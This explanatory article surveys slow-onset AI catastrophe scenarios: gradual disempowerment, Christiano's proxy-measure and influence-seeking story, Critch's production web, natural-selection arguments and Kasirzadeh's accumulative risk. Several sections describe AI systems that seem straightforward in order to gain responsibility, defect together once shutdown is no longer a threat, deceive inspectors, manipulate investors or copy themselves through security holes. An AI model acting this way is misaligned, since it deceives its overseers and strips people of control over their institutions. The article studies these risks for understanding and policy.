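# Slow-onset AI catastrophe: the scenarios, the arguments for them, and why governments find them hard to act on

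## What a slow AI catastrophe is

A slow AI catastrophe is an existential catastrophe that AI brings about through many small steps, without a single decisive attack. In some scenarios people die out, and in others they live on, perhaps comfortably, under institutions they can no longer control. Writers usually contrast it with a sudden takeover, in which AI systems quickly seize control from people.

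In a slow AI catastrophe, people lose control gradually, through decisions that each make sense at the time. Some years into a country's heavy use of AI, a large company's board might reject the strategy its AI system recommends, then return to it when the share price drops because the system's strategy was better. Officials who want to change a public service might find that nobody in the ministry understands the system behind it well enough to do so. Elections would still take place, but every serious candidate would rely on AI advisers, because the candidates without them had lost. The early buyers of AI systems would have done well, so their competitors would have followed, and a historian could put all the contracts in order without finding the day on which people lost control. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes boards, officials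 and politicians in much this position, with AI systems that follow human directions and do not actively deceive anyone.

### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and reserved "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. By this standard, a world of well-fed people might qualify if they had permanently lost any say in their future, while a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could recover from it.

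That last judgement is disputable. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. So whether an outcome is a catastrophe depends partly on values, in particular on whether people would have agreed to it.

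Lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can reverse in practice, separates an existential catastrophe from a bad century. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond when AI systems escape human control, distinguishes cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from cases in which it is impossible. The impossible cases need not end in extinction. They range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and they last indefinitely. Irreversibility alone does not make something a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI written for policymakers, draws an analogy with computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

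Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, with or without human review. Reviewed and unreviewed delegation can be hard to tell apart. A clerk who approves two hundred AI-drafted letters an hour is officially reviewing them, just like a clerk who reads every letter, but has little time to check each one.

The alignment of an AI system is how far it does what people want. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves it to context whether those people are developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that sets rents to maximise a landlord's income, as the landlord asked, is aligned with the landlord but may be badly misaligned with the tenants. People also speak of the alignment of an institution, such as a state or an economy, with the public. An AI system can be aligned with its operator while the institution around it gradually becomes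 misaligned with everyone else.

### Three questions inside the word "gradual"

People who call a catastrophe gradual may mean that it happens slowly, that it includes no event people at the time could recognise as the loss of control, or that no AI system intends it. A catastrophe can have one of these features without the others.

"Intends" seems to assume a mind, so it needs defining. The *International AI Safety Report* defines deception, scheming and similar capabilities purely by what a system does, with no claim about sentience. Intention can be defined the same way here, so that an AI system intends the outcome if it acts as though taking or keeping control were part of its plan.

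| Case | How fast | Visible moment of no return | Does an AI system intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence attacks without warning | Fast | Yes, though perhaps too late to matter | Yes |
| AI systems gain influence slowly, then defect together | Slow build-up, fast ending | Only at the end | Yes |
| A human group uses AI to seize power | Either | Usually | No, the people do |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow, or at least incremental | No | Not necessarily |

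The surprise attack is the oldest of these scenarios. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person across intellectual work. In Bostrom's example, someone gives one a maths problem, and to find the answer it rebuilds the solar system's matter as one huge computer, killing the person who asked. The entry in the last column is "yes" because control over the matter is part of the plan, even though the death is a by-product.

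In the joint defection scenario, many AI systems spread through the economy and behave well for as long as bad behaviour would get them shut down. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack gives them a chance to take control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this scenario in 2019. It is not a slow catastrophe in the sense used here, because the AI systems take control in a short episode, even though the preparation takes years. But an observer halfway through might have great trouble telling it apart from gradual disempowerment, because in both scenarios AI systems do more and more of the work and mostly do it well.

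Bostrom also described a human power grab, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and so imposes its own values on everyone who comes after. The AI system may be perfectly aligned with its owners. Unlike a coup of this kind, a slow build-up of power in a few firms or offices might not happen at an identifiable time. It could come close to gradual disempowerment, except that somebody would still be in charge.

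The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from the computer scientist Jan Kulveit and co-authors. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought in each, partly because those institutions serve people in return for work and cooperation, which they would no longer need. No AI system has to want this. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the co-author David Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, called it slightly counterintuitive that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' instructions. The table entry is "not necessarily" because the argument allows for AI systems with plans of their own but does not depend on them.

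More than one of the four cases could happen. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects many earlier and more dramatic ways for things to go wrong, and treats gradual disempowerment as a danger that remains in worlds that would otherwise have survived them. On this view, a society could solve the technical problem of alignment and still suffer a slow catastrophe.

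### Ten years and ten minutes

The definition has to account for catastrophes that build slowly but end suddenly. Suppose a society spends ten years handing its electricity grid, payments and food distribution to AI systems, lets the manual skills lapse and scraps the old equipment. Then a fault spreads from one system to the next and stops all three services within ten minutes, and nobody knows how to restart them.

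Measured by the clock, this is sudden, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a reason to measure it differently. In *The date of AI Takeover*, he argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much. He says this could come years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch for. In the grid example, it probably came on an unremarkable day when the last team able to run the network by hand broke up.

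A rough test is to ask whether the same failure would have been catastrophic in an earlier year. In year one, engineers would have switched to manual control, and the country would have faced about a week of disruption. The fault became catastrophic because of the decade of delegation, so this case counts as slow. It resembles what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which smaller AI harms weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. If the ten minutes would have been just as deadly in year one, for example because a laboratory machine released a lethal virus, then the delegation did not make them deadly and the catastrophe is sudden. If the AI systems stopped the grid together in order to take control, this is the joint defection case again, however long they waited.

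There may be no exact point of no return. People can lose influence over the future gradually, over many years, and may have lost some already, so any single date seems to be an approximation. This does little to weaken the definition of a slow catastrophe, which requires only a period at whose start people could have changed course and by whose end they could not. It is a bigger problem for anyone who plans to act just before the deadline.

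### How slow is slow

A "gradual" catastrophe may still take only a few years. Kulveit and colleagues contrast incremental progress with an abrupt takeover, but incremental progress can be quick. The speed depends a lot on how long firms and governments take to put a capable system to work once it exists. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this delay the diffusion gap. It runs from the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, and it includes releasing the system, clearing regulatory hurdles and training it for particular uses. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

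These are one writer's guesses about who does the work, which is not quite the same as who makes the decisions. A board can automate most of its staff and still make its own decisions, at least for a while. Still, three years is less than the full term of most parliaments. A change over that period would be much slower than a surprise attack, but very fast compared with the passage of a major law.

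### From "whimpers" to the evening news

Bostrom's 2002 paper already included slow endings in its four categories of existential risk: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into anything greater, and in a shriek it does develop, but into a very narrow and undesirable form. In a whimper, an advanced "posthuman" civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree. In his main example, evolutionary competition favours whatever spreads best and over time eliminates everything that does not help with spreading.

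Bostrom thought a whimper might take a very long time, but that early choices could decide its outcome because it might be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun. That idea has lasted, but much else has changed. Bostrom placed AI mainly among bangs and shrieks, as a badly programmed superintelligence or the tool of a small group. His whimpers start after humanity has become posthuman, whereas gradual disempowerment starts with ordinary companies and ministries. A version in which people live on comfortably but control nothing is arguably closer to a crunch, which Bostrom rated much less likely than a bang.

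The idea was slow to attract wider attention. Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in 2025, in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference. Mowshowitz, who had been trying to make a similar point for some time, welcomed it as the good paper the subject had lacked. By October 2026, general news outlets were covering the scenario. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) said it may be the hardest to stop. A day later, Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, highlighted Kulveit's point that the process needs no "deliberate scheme or powergrab by AI systems". This coverage shows interest in the scenario but is not evidence that it is likely.

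### Active and passive loss of control

Policy documents usually discuss these dangers under the heading "loss of control". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines this as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and distinguishes an active form from a passive one. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems whose choices are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking the systems because they trust them and nobody requires it. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

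The distinction between active and passive loss of control depends on intent, so either kind can be fast or slow. The joint defection is active but takes years to prepare. Passive loss could be quick if several armies handed their air defences to AI within a year of one another. The human power grab is neither kind, because a person remains in control.

Active scenarios have received most of the attention. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says passive ones have received "particularly limited study" and that researchers have described only in general terms how either kind could lead to catastrophe. The 2026 edition gives passive scenarios less space. It concentrates on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and its loss-of-control section covers only active scenarios. A footnote there defines passive loss of control as broad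 adoption that undermines human control through over-reliance on AI, and refers readers to a separate section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar scenarios. That section mostly concerns individuals' skills and judgement rather than the public's ability to redirect its institutions.

The narrowing limits what tests of AI systems can reveal. The 2026 edition names three factors that would allow loss of control: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Passive loss requires neither the ability nor the propensity, so an evaluator could test every AI system in the country for both, find neither, and learn very little about whether people still make the decisions.

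Definitions of loss of control still vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published six months after the report, again counts passively ceding control as loss of control, alongside active undermining. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, clear definition in the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found none.

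## Catastrophe from measurable goals and competitive automation

If no AI system attacks, something else has to move people towards giving up control. Before Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in 2025, writers had already proposed two such forces. Organisations tend to pursue goals they can measure, and they compete with one another by automating, which some writers describe as a kind of natural selection.

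### Easy and hard to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how things could go wrong if developers never learn to build AI systems that try to do what people want. In the first of the post's two parts, Christiano distinguishes tasks with quick, measurable results from tasks without them. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several kinds of message and keep the ones that work. This method isn't available to a friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Likewise, it is easier to test ways of reducing reported crime than ways of preventing crime.

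Organisations already favour goals they can measure, and machine learning strengthens this tendency by letting them search through far more strategies than human staff could try. Christiano expects people to use it to pursue measurable proxies for what they want, which would work for a while. A police force, for example, would reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, at first perhaps by policing better, but eventually by hiding its failures and putting pressure on people who complain. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to achieve something with the money, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

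People would notice some of this and repair the measures. But as the system grew more complicated, the repairs would become too hard for people to work out, so they would hand that job to AI systems too, and those systems would also pursue something easy to measure. There might never be a time when everyone agreed that things had gone off course. A country that slowed down sharply would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Well-informed people would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, since people really would be getting richer and the forces at work would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

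### A stylised agency

In a hypothetical example, an employment office has 100 units of effort to split between how many people it places in jobs this quarter (*m*), which is measured, and whether the jobs suit them (*u*), which is not. True welfare is the square root of *m* × *u*, but the office's budget depends on *m* alone.

| Measured outcome (*m*) | Unmeasured outcome (*u*) | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
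| 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | about 10 |

When the score reaches 99, the office reports its best results ever, but welfare has fallen by four-fifths from its peak. The early increases give little warning. Raising the score from 20 to 50 makes people better off, so the target has a good record at first, and going from 50 to 60 lowers welfare by only one point. Going from 90 to 99 lowers it by about twenty.

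The result depends on the formula, under which each outcome is worthless without the other. If welfare were the plain average of *m* and *u*, it would stay at 50 however the office split its effort. The example also holds total effort fixed, and AI would presumably raise it. An office that put 99% of its effort into placements would need about 500 units to return welfare to 50. With 1,000 units, people would be twice as well off as at the start, though an even split would make them ten times as well off.

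A bad proxy measure can therefore waste most of what AI makes possible without making anyone poorer. The waste becomes an existential catastrophe only if people also lose the power to change the split, and this is the part of Christiano's story with the least quantitative support. The example also understates the possible waste, because a placement has some value, whereas Christiano's police force can improve its figures without preventing any crime.

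### Systems that seek influence

The second part of the post is about AI systems that behave as though they were trying to gain influence. Developers train a system by trying a vast number of variants and keeping those that do best on a test. A variant that seeks influence would also do well, because performing well is how a system gets deployed and trusted. Developers could not use the test score alone to tell it apart from a variant that simply does the job.

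Christiano was unsure how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, and few goals match what its developers intended, which suggests that influence-seeking could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

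Once such systems exist, they are hard to find and remove. If managers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, the best way for a system to gain responsibility is to seem straightforward. Human inspectors can catch a system only if they understand it better than it understands them. Once they no longer do, they have to automate the inspection, and the automated inspectors may have the same fault.

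Some failures would be visible along the way, such as an automated company that might disappear with its customers' money. But if people handled the small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into a larger response. Christiano's story ends in joint defection, which begins when a few automated systems fail and disrupt others. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

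AI systems can fail together even if none of them seeks influence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that AI agents built on the same underlying model can all confidently make the same mistake at once. To the person monitoring them, this looks like independent agents agreeing. Shared mistakes also weaken the common practice of using one language model to check another's work.

In the comments under the post, Christiano later called the first part misleading about timing, because the period in which people lose control might be short. A takeover by force could follow in about a year, a point some press coverage missed. The commenter Carl Shulman doubted that an intermediate state would last even that long. So the scenario that many people cite as the model of a slow catastrophe may be slow only compared with a surprise attack. Christiano added that he thought the median outcome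 was that people would solve AI alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Two years later, in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano still pictured failure by default as a gradual drift, but he put more emphasis on delegation. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever comes of them. Taking the work back would be hard because no alternative would be nearly as efficient. By the time people were sure that things had gone badly, the AI systems might also control the means of choosing an alternative. He guessed that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the most likely danger he described was a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. Bad proxy measures could contribute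 to that, but it could also happen without them.

### The production web

The computer scientist Andrew Critch started from competition. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system causes it:

1. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software, which reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff for them.
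2. Firms that keep making decisions the old way fall behind. The software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms close deals faster than the rest and begin to form an economy of their own. It covers materials, property, construction and utilities, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together these firms can run without buying from anyone else. This closed loop is the production web.
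4. One firm in the web adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines replace the human workers at most of the web's firms, who leave with very generous retirement packages.
5. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Because goods are so cheap, lawyers struggle to show that the firms harm consumers.
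6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or appeasing them. When everyone finally agrees that the companies are a danger, people need them for the basics of life and cannot stop them.
7. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with different details but nearly the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but firms move to countries with looser rules, which boom, and the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in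 front. If this is right, shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would achieve little, because competitors would take over its role. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as aligning individual systems.

Two years later, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies AI risks by who is responsible for them, retold the story with some changes. In this version, the average quality of life rises in almost every country before anything goes wrong. The firms' software has learned its aims by imitating human business leaders, and pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. The ending is also more open. At best, governments coordinate a shutdown and people live through decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine. At worst, there is a war against the automated companies, or humanity dies before it can organise a defence.

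Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a precedent. Trading programs from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can jointly produce a result that none of their owners wanted. It is much weaker evidence for a slow-onset catastrophe, because everybody could see the crash and people could reverse the damage. Their example of lasting dependence is the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate.

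The production web might not arise if every AI system did exactly what its owners asked. Even a fully automated firm could have human shareholders, and a faithful system would presumably warn them that it was depleting the oxygen they need and stop if they told it to. Critch's companies behave differently because their real objectives are opaque sets of parameters, tuned for productivity early in the boom. The story therefore contains misaligned AI systems, even though none of them rebels. If the systems were aligned, the damage would have to come from costs that firms impose on one another and on everyone else. For example, one firm that spared farmland would save very little of it and might lose customers to a firm that did not.

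### Two firms and their human reviewers

A small game, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Two firms each earn 6 when both pay people to review their AI systems' decisions. A firm that drops review saves 1 in wages. If its rival still reviews, the firm that dropped review is also faster and takes business worth 4 from the rival. But uncaught mistakes damage trust in the whole industry, so each firm that drops review costs both firms 2.

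| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 0, B earns 9 |
| **Firm A drops review** | A earns 9, B earns 0 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

A earns 3 more by dropping review, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by both keeping it. The AI systems make ordinary mistakes and otherwise do as they are told. Even if the managers understand the whole table, they may be unable to reach the better outcome alone.

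A fine of 4 for operating without review would lead each firm to choose review. Both should welcome the fine, since each would again earn 6. But if the mistakes hurt only outsiders, each firm would earn 7 when neither reviewed, and both would have a reason to lobby against the fine. The fine also fails if a firm can keep one reviewer who approves everything, or move to a country that has no such rule. Critch and Russell note that patchy regulation may only determine where harmful algorithms operate. They propose institutions that would monitor the automated economy as a whole and regularly assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it.

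### Natural selection among AI systems

Over many rounds, this sort of competition also changes which AI systems exist. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. "Selfish" here means that a system spreads itself at others' expense, and implies no conscious motive.

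To support the first premise, Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy the successful ones more. The conditions are easy to meet, and Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet them too.

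The argument depends more on the second premise. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a less careful rival tells its own system not to get caught. The rival's system has every option the first one has, plus some illegal ones, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy the rival. Oversight weakens in a similar way. People check the outputs closely at first, but after months without a correction, somebody cuts the checks to save money. Hendrycks expects war to make such choices harder to resist. Leaders who expected certain defeat without autonomous weapons might rationally accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

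Small advantages compound. If half of all AI agents start under the strict rule and half under the loose one, and companies copy the loose kind 10% more often in each round, the loose kind makes up 72% of agents after ten rounds and over 99% after fifty. The equation that Hendrycks relies on to extend Darwin's logic beyond biology, the Price equation, expresses this in general form. When copies resemble their originals, the change in a trait's average value is

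Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how much each individual gets copied, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait get copied more. Nothing in the equation makes it positive for selfishness. If companies copied the loose kind 10% less often, it would be down to about half a per cent after fifty rounds.

The term "selfish" is also broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts a system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no concept of humans. Competition surely selects for selfish AI in that sense. It does not follow that competition selects for systems that deceive people and resist being switched off, as the frightening version of the conclusion requires.

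### Who does the selecting

The main objection to Hendrycks's argument comes from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people chose which dogs to breed. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because he shows that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. They argue that AI systems are still domesticated, since developers decide what to release and what to abandon. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Developers also have every reason to get rid of a system that shows signs of deceit.

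They argue that competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because regulators insisted and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. In the two-firm game, similar behavior by customers would move business worth 4 towards the firm that kept its reviewers, removing the incentive to drop them. But passengers risk their own lives on an unsafe plane, while a company that buys a marketing system that uses unscrupulous methods profits from them as long as nobody finds out, and the harm falls mostly on other people. Whether AI buyers behave like passengers probably varies a lot by use.

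Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a nuclear reactor, and that its makers understand it less well. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems which "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, draws much the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But *Evolvable AI* argues that domestication is a falsely reassuring precedent. People bred farm animals for traits like fur colour or milk, which didn't affect whether they could control the animals, whereas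 developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what keeps people in charge. There is also no central breeder when anyone can download and modify a model.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that breeders are still breeders even when there are a thousand of them, and that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The second answer is weaker, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board and so has few ways to escape control however strong it gets. Boudry does expect some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or on purpose, and predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no final winner.

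In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, pointed to experiments in which AI systems had already exploited security holes to copy themselves without explicit prompting or authorisation. They do not call this evolution yet, but it is a step towards the ecosystem scenario. According to a notice from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they favour "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. This would be hard to achieve because people can already download capable models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot apply the breeder–ecosystem distinction until somebody defines measurable thresholds for it.

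Müller and colleagues also make an argument in their reply that applies even if people keep complete control over which systems survive. As AI systems grow more complex, they argue, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Christiano's problem with proxy measures applies here too, because a developer who discards every system that looks deceptive keeps both the honest ones and any that deceive too well to be caught. Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything, so natural selection cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks, but Christiano's influence-seeking systems come from training and don't depend on competition for survival in the wild. Boudry cites rising scores on alignment tests as evidence that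 domestication is working, and they may well be, although these scores are also a proxy measure.

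## Small harms that add up to collapse

In Christiano's and Critch's stories, AI systems, or the firms that run on them, gain control that people cannot take back. But a society could also become dangerously weak without anyone gaining control of it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that familiar harms from AI, such as disinformation, cybercrime, surveillance and job losses, could weaken a society in this way.

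### Two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that artificial superintelligence could cause "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

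Only the decisive hypothesis requires a superintelligence. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the accumulative danger could therefore remain even if technical limits stopped anyone from building extremely capable AI, because it comes from the use of AI across many connected institutions.

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as a representative of the decisive view. Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "a single decisive event", the point in history where humanity failed, and not a combination of events that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh objects that this overlooks a second route to catastrophe, the accumulation of smaller harms. She compares it to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

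The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. The accumulative hypothesis also includes a final event, which Ord could call the decisive moment. Kasirzadeh adds that this event is fatal only because of the damage that came before it.

### From disturbance to threshold

To explain how small harms could do this, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. It follows a failure through four steps:

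1. **An initial disturbance.** A software bug, for example, causes one AI model to produce wrong results.
2. **Spread through a network.** Other systems use those results and go wrong too, much as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.
3. **Amplification.** Failed parts overload the parts that still work, or an error circulates in a feedback loop and grows each time round.
4. **A transition at a threshold.** Past a certain point, one more small push abruptly changes how the whole system behaves, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

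A superintelligence would go through these steps quickly, because it would be connected to almost everything and nothing would resist it. On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and the effects spread along particular connections until they meet. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next. For instance, job losses might reduce trust in government, which would make it harder to pass laws that could help.

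### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of nearly everything people do.

By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, with more skill each time. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, so officials presumably hear less about what is going wrong. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world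 economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs with separate technology and finance.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Each of the earlier harms makes the response harder. Financial markets were already unstable, and the blackouts cause a crash, which sets off riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to help restore order. Automated systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

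Each step in the scenario is plausible, but the trigger is a poor illustration of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, and an attack that blacks out three continents is not modest. It might devastate a healthy society too. The accumulated harms do help explain how the attack became possible, since the attackers could exploit insecure devices that had built up over years. But the scenario doesn't include the same attack on the world of 2025 for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from lost resilience.

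### The same shock, five harms later

A hypothetical example can make that comparison. Suppose a shock knocks out 30% of a country's essential services. The services depend on one another, so every week the outage grows by a fifth of its current size, while repair crews restore a fixed number of percentage points, *R*. If *D* is the percentage out of action this week, next week's figure is

1.2 × *D* − *R*

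The outage shrinks only if *R* is more than a fifth of *D*, so the country can recover from any outage smaller than 5 × *R*. *R* starts at 10, and then five successive AI harms each lower it by 1. For example, forged messages might send crews to the wrong place, or a utility might have replaced the engineers who knew the old equipment.

| AI harms so far | Weekly repairs (*R*) | Outage too large to recover from | What happens after a 30% outage |
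|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | Recovery in about 5 weeks |
| 1 | 9 | 45% | Recovery in about 6 weeks |
| 2 | 8 | 40% | Recovery in about 8 weeks |
| 3 | 7 | 35% | Recovery in about 11 weeks |
| 4 | 6 | 30% | The outage stays at 30% |
| 5 | 5 | 25% | Everything fails within about 15 weeks |

Each of these harms alone would add about a week to the recovery, and few people would call that an existential risk. All five together turn a five-week emergency into a collapse, even though the shock is the same size.

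Recovery takes longer and longer as the country approaches the threshold, which gives some warning. With all five harms in place, the country would still recover from a smaller shock of 20%, but in nine weeks instead of the original three. An official who recorded only whether services came back, and not how long they took, would miss this warning.

Weakness can be even harder to see in real systems. Vredenburgh treats financial crises as the model case of accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. The system remained robust until reserves fell below a tipping point.

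Resilience can also fall when AI works well. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, quotes a specialist in food and water security who warns that relying too much on any one technology makes farmers less resilient, because resilience depends on a variety of crops and techniques. A farm run very efficiently by an AI system may have dropped the crops and methods it would need if the system failed.

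### Breakdown and disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment, since both are slow and neither requires a hostile AI system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under one heading, "gradual or accumulative loss of control". It defines this in Kasirzadeh's terms, as weakening resilience followed by a critical event, but illustrates it with an economy in which AI displaces human labour. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the term "accumulative" to risks that build up through people's repeated interactions with AI systems.

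Accumulative risk ends in a breakdown, when the power goes off and institutions stop working. But gradual disempowerment needs no trigger, and institutions may work very well under it, so a government watching for blackouts and bank failures would see nothing wrong.

A remedy for one danger can therefore worsen the other. Suppose the country in the example hands grid repair to an AI system that doubles *R*. The country can now survive much larger shocks, so its accumulative risk falls. But a more resilient economy is good for people only while it still serves them, and if the human crews then disband, the country has moved closer to an economy that people cannot steer. The system's reliability also makes it harder to argue for taking the work back.

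### Where the argument is weakest

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but she leaves their values to later work. She suggests setting them by combining risk assessments, historical trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring. Until somebody does, the hypothesis is very hard to test, because whether a society survives a shock or collapses, the threshold can be chosen afterwards to fit the outcome. In the worked example, the threshold is exactly five times the weekly repairs only because the example assumes that outages grow by a fifth each week, and nobody knows that growth rate for a real society.

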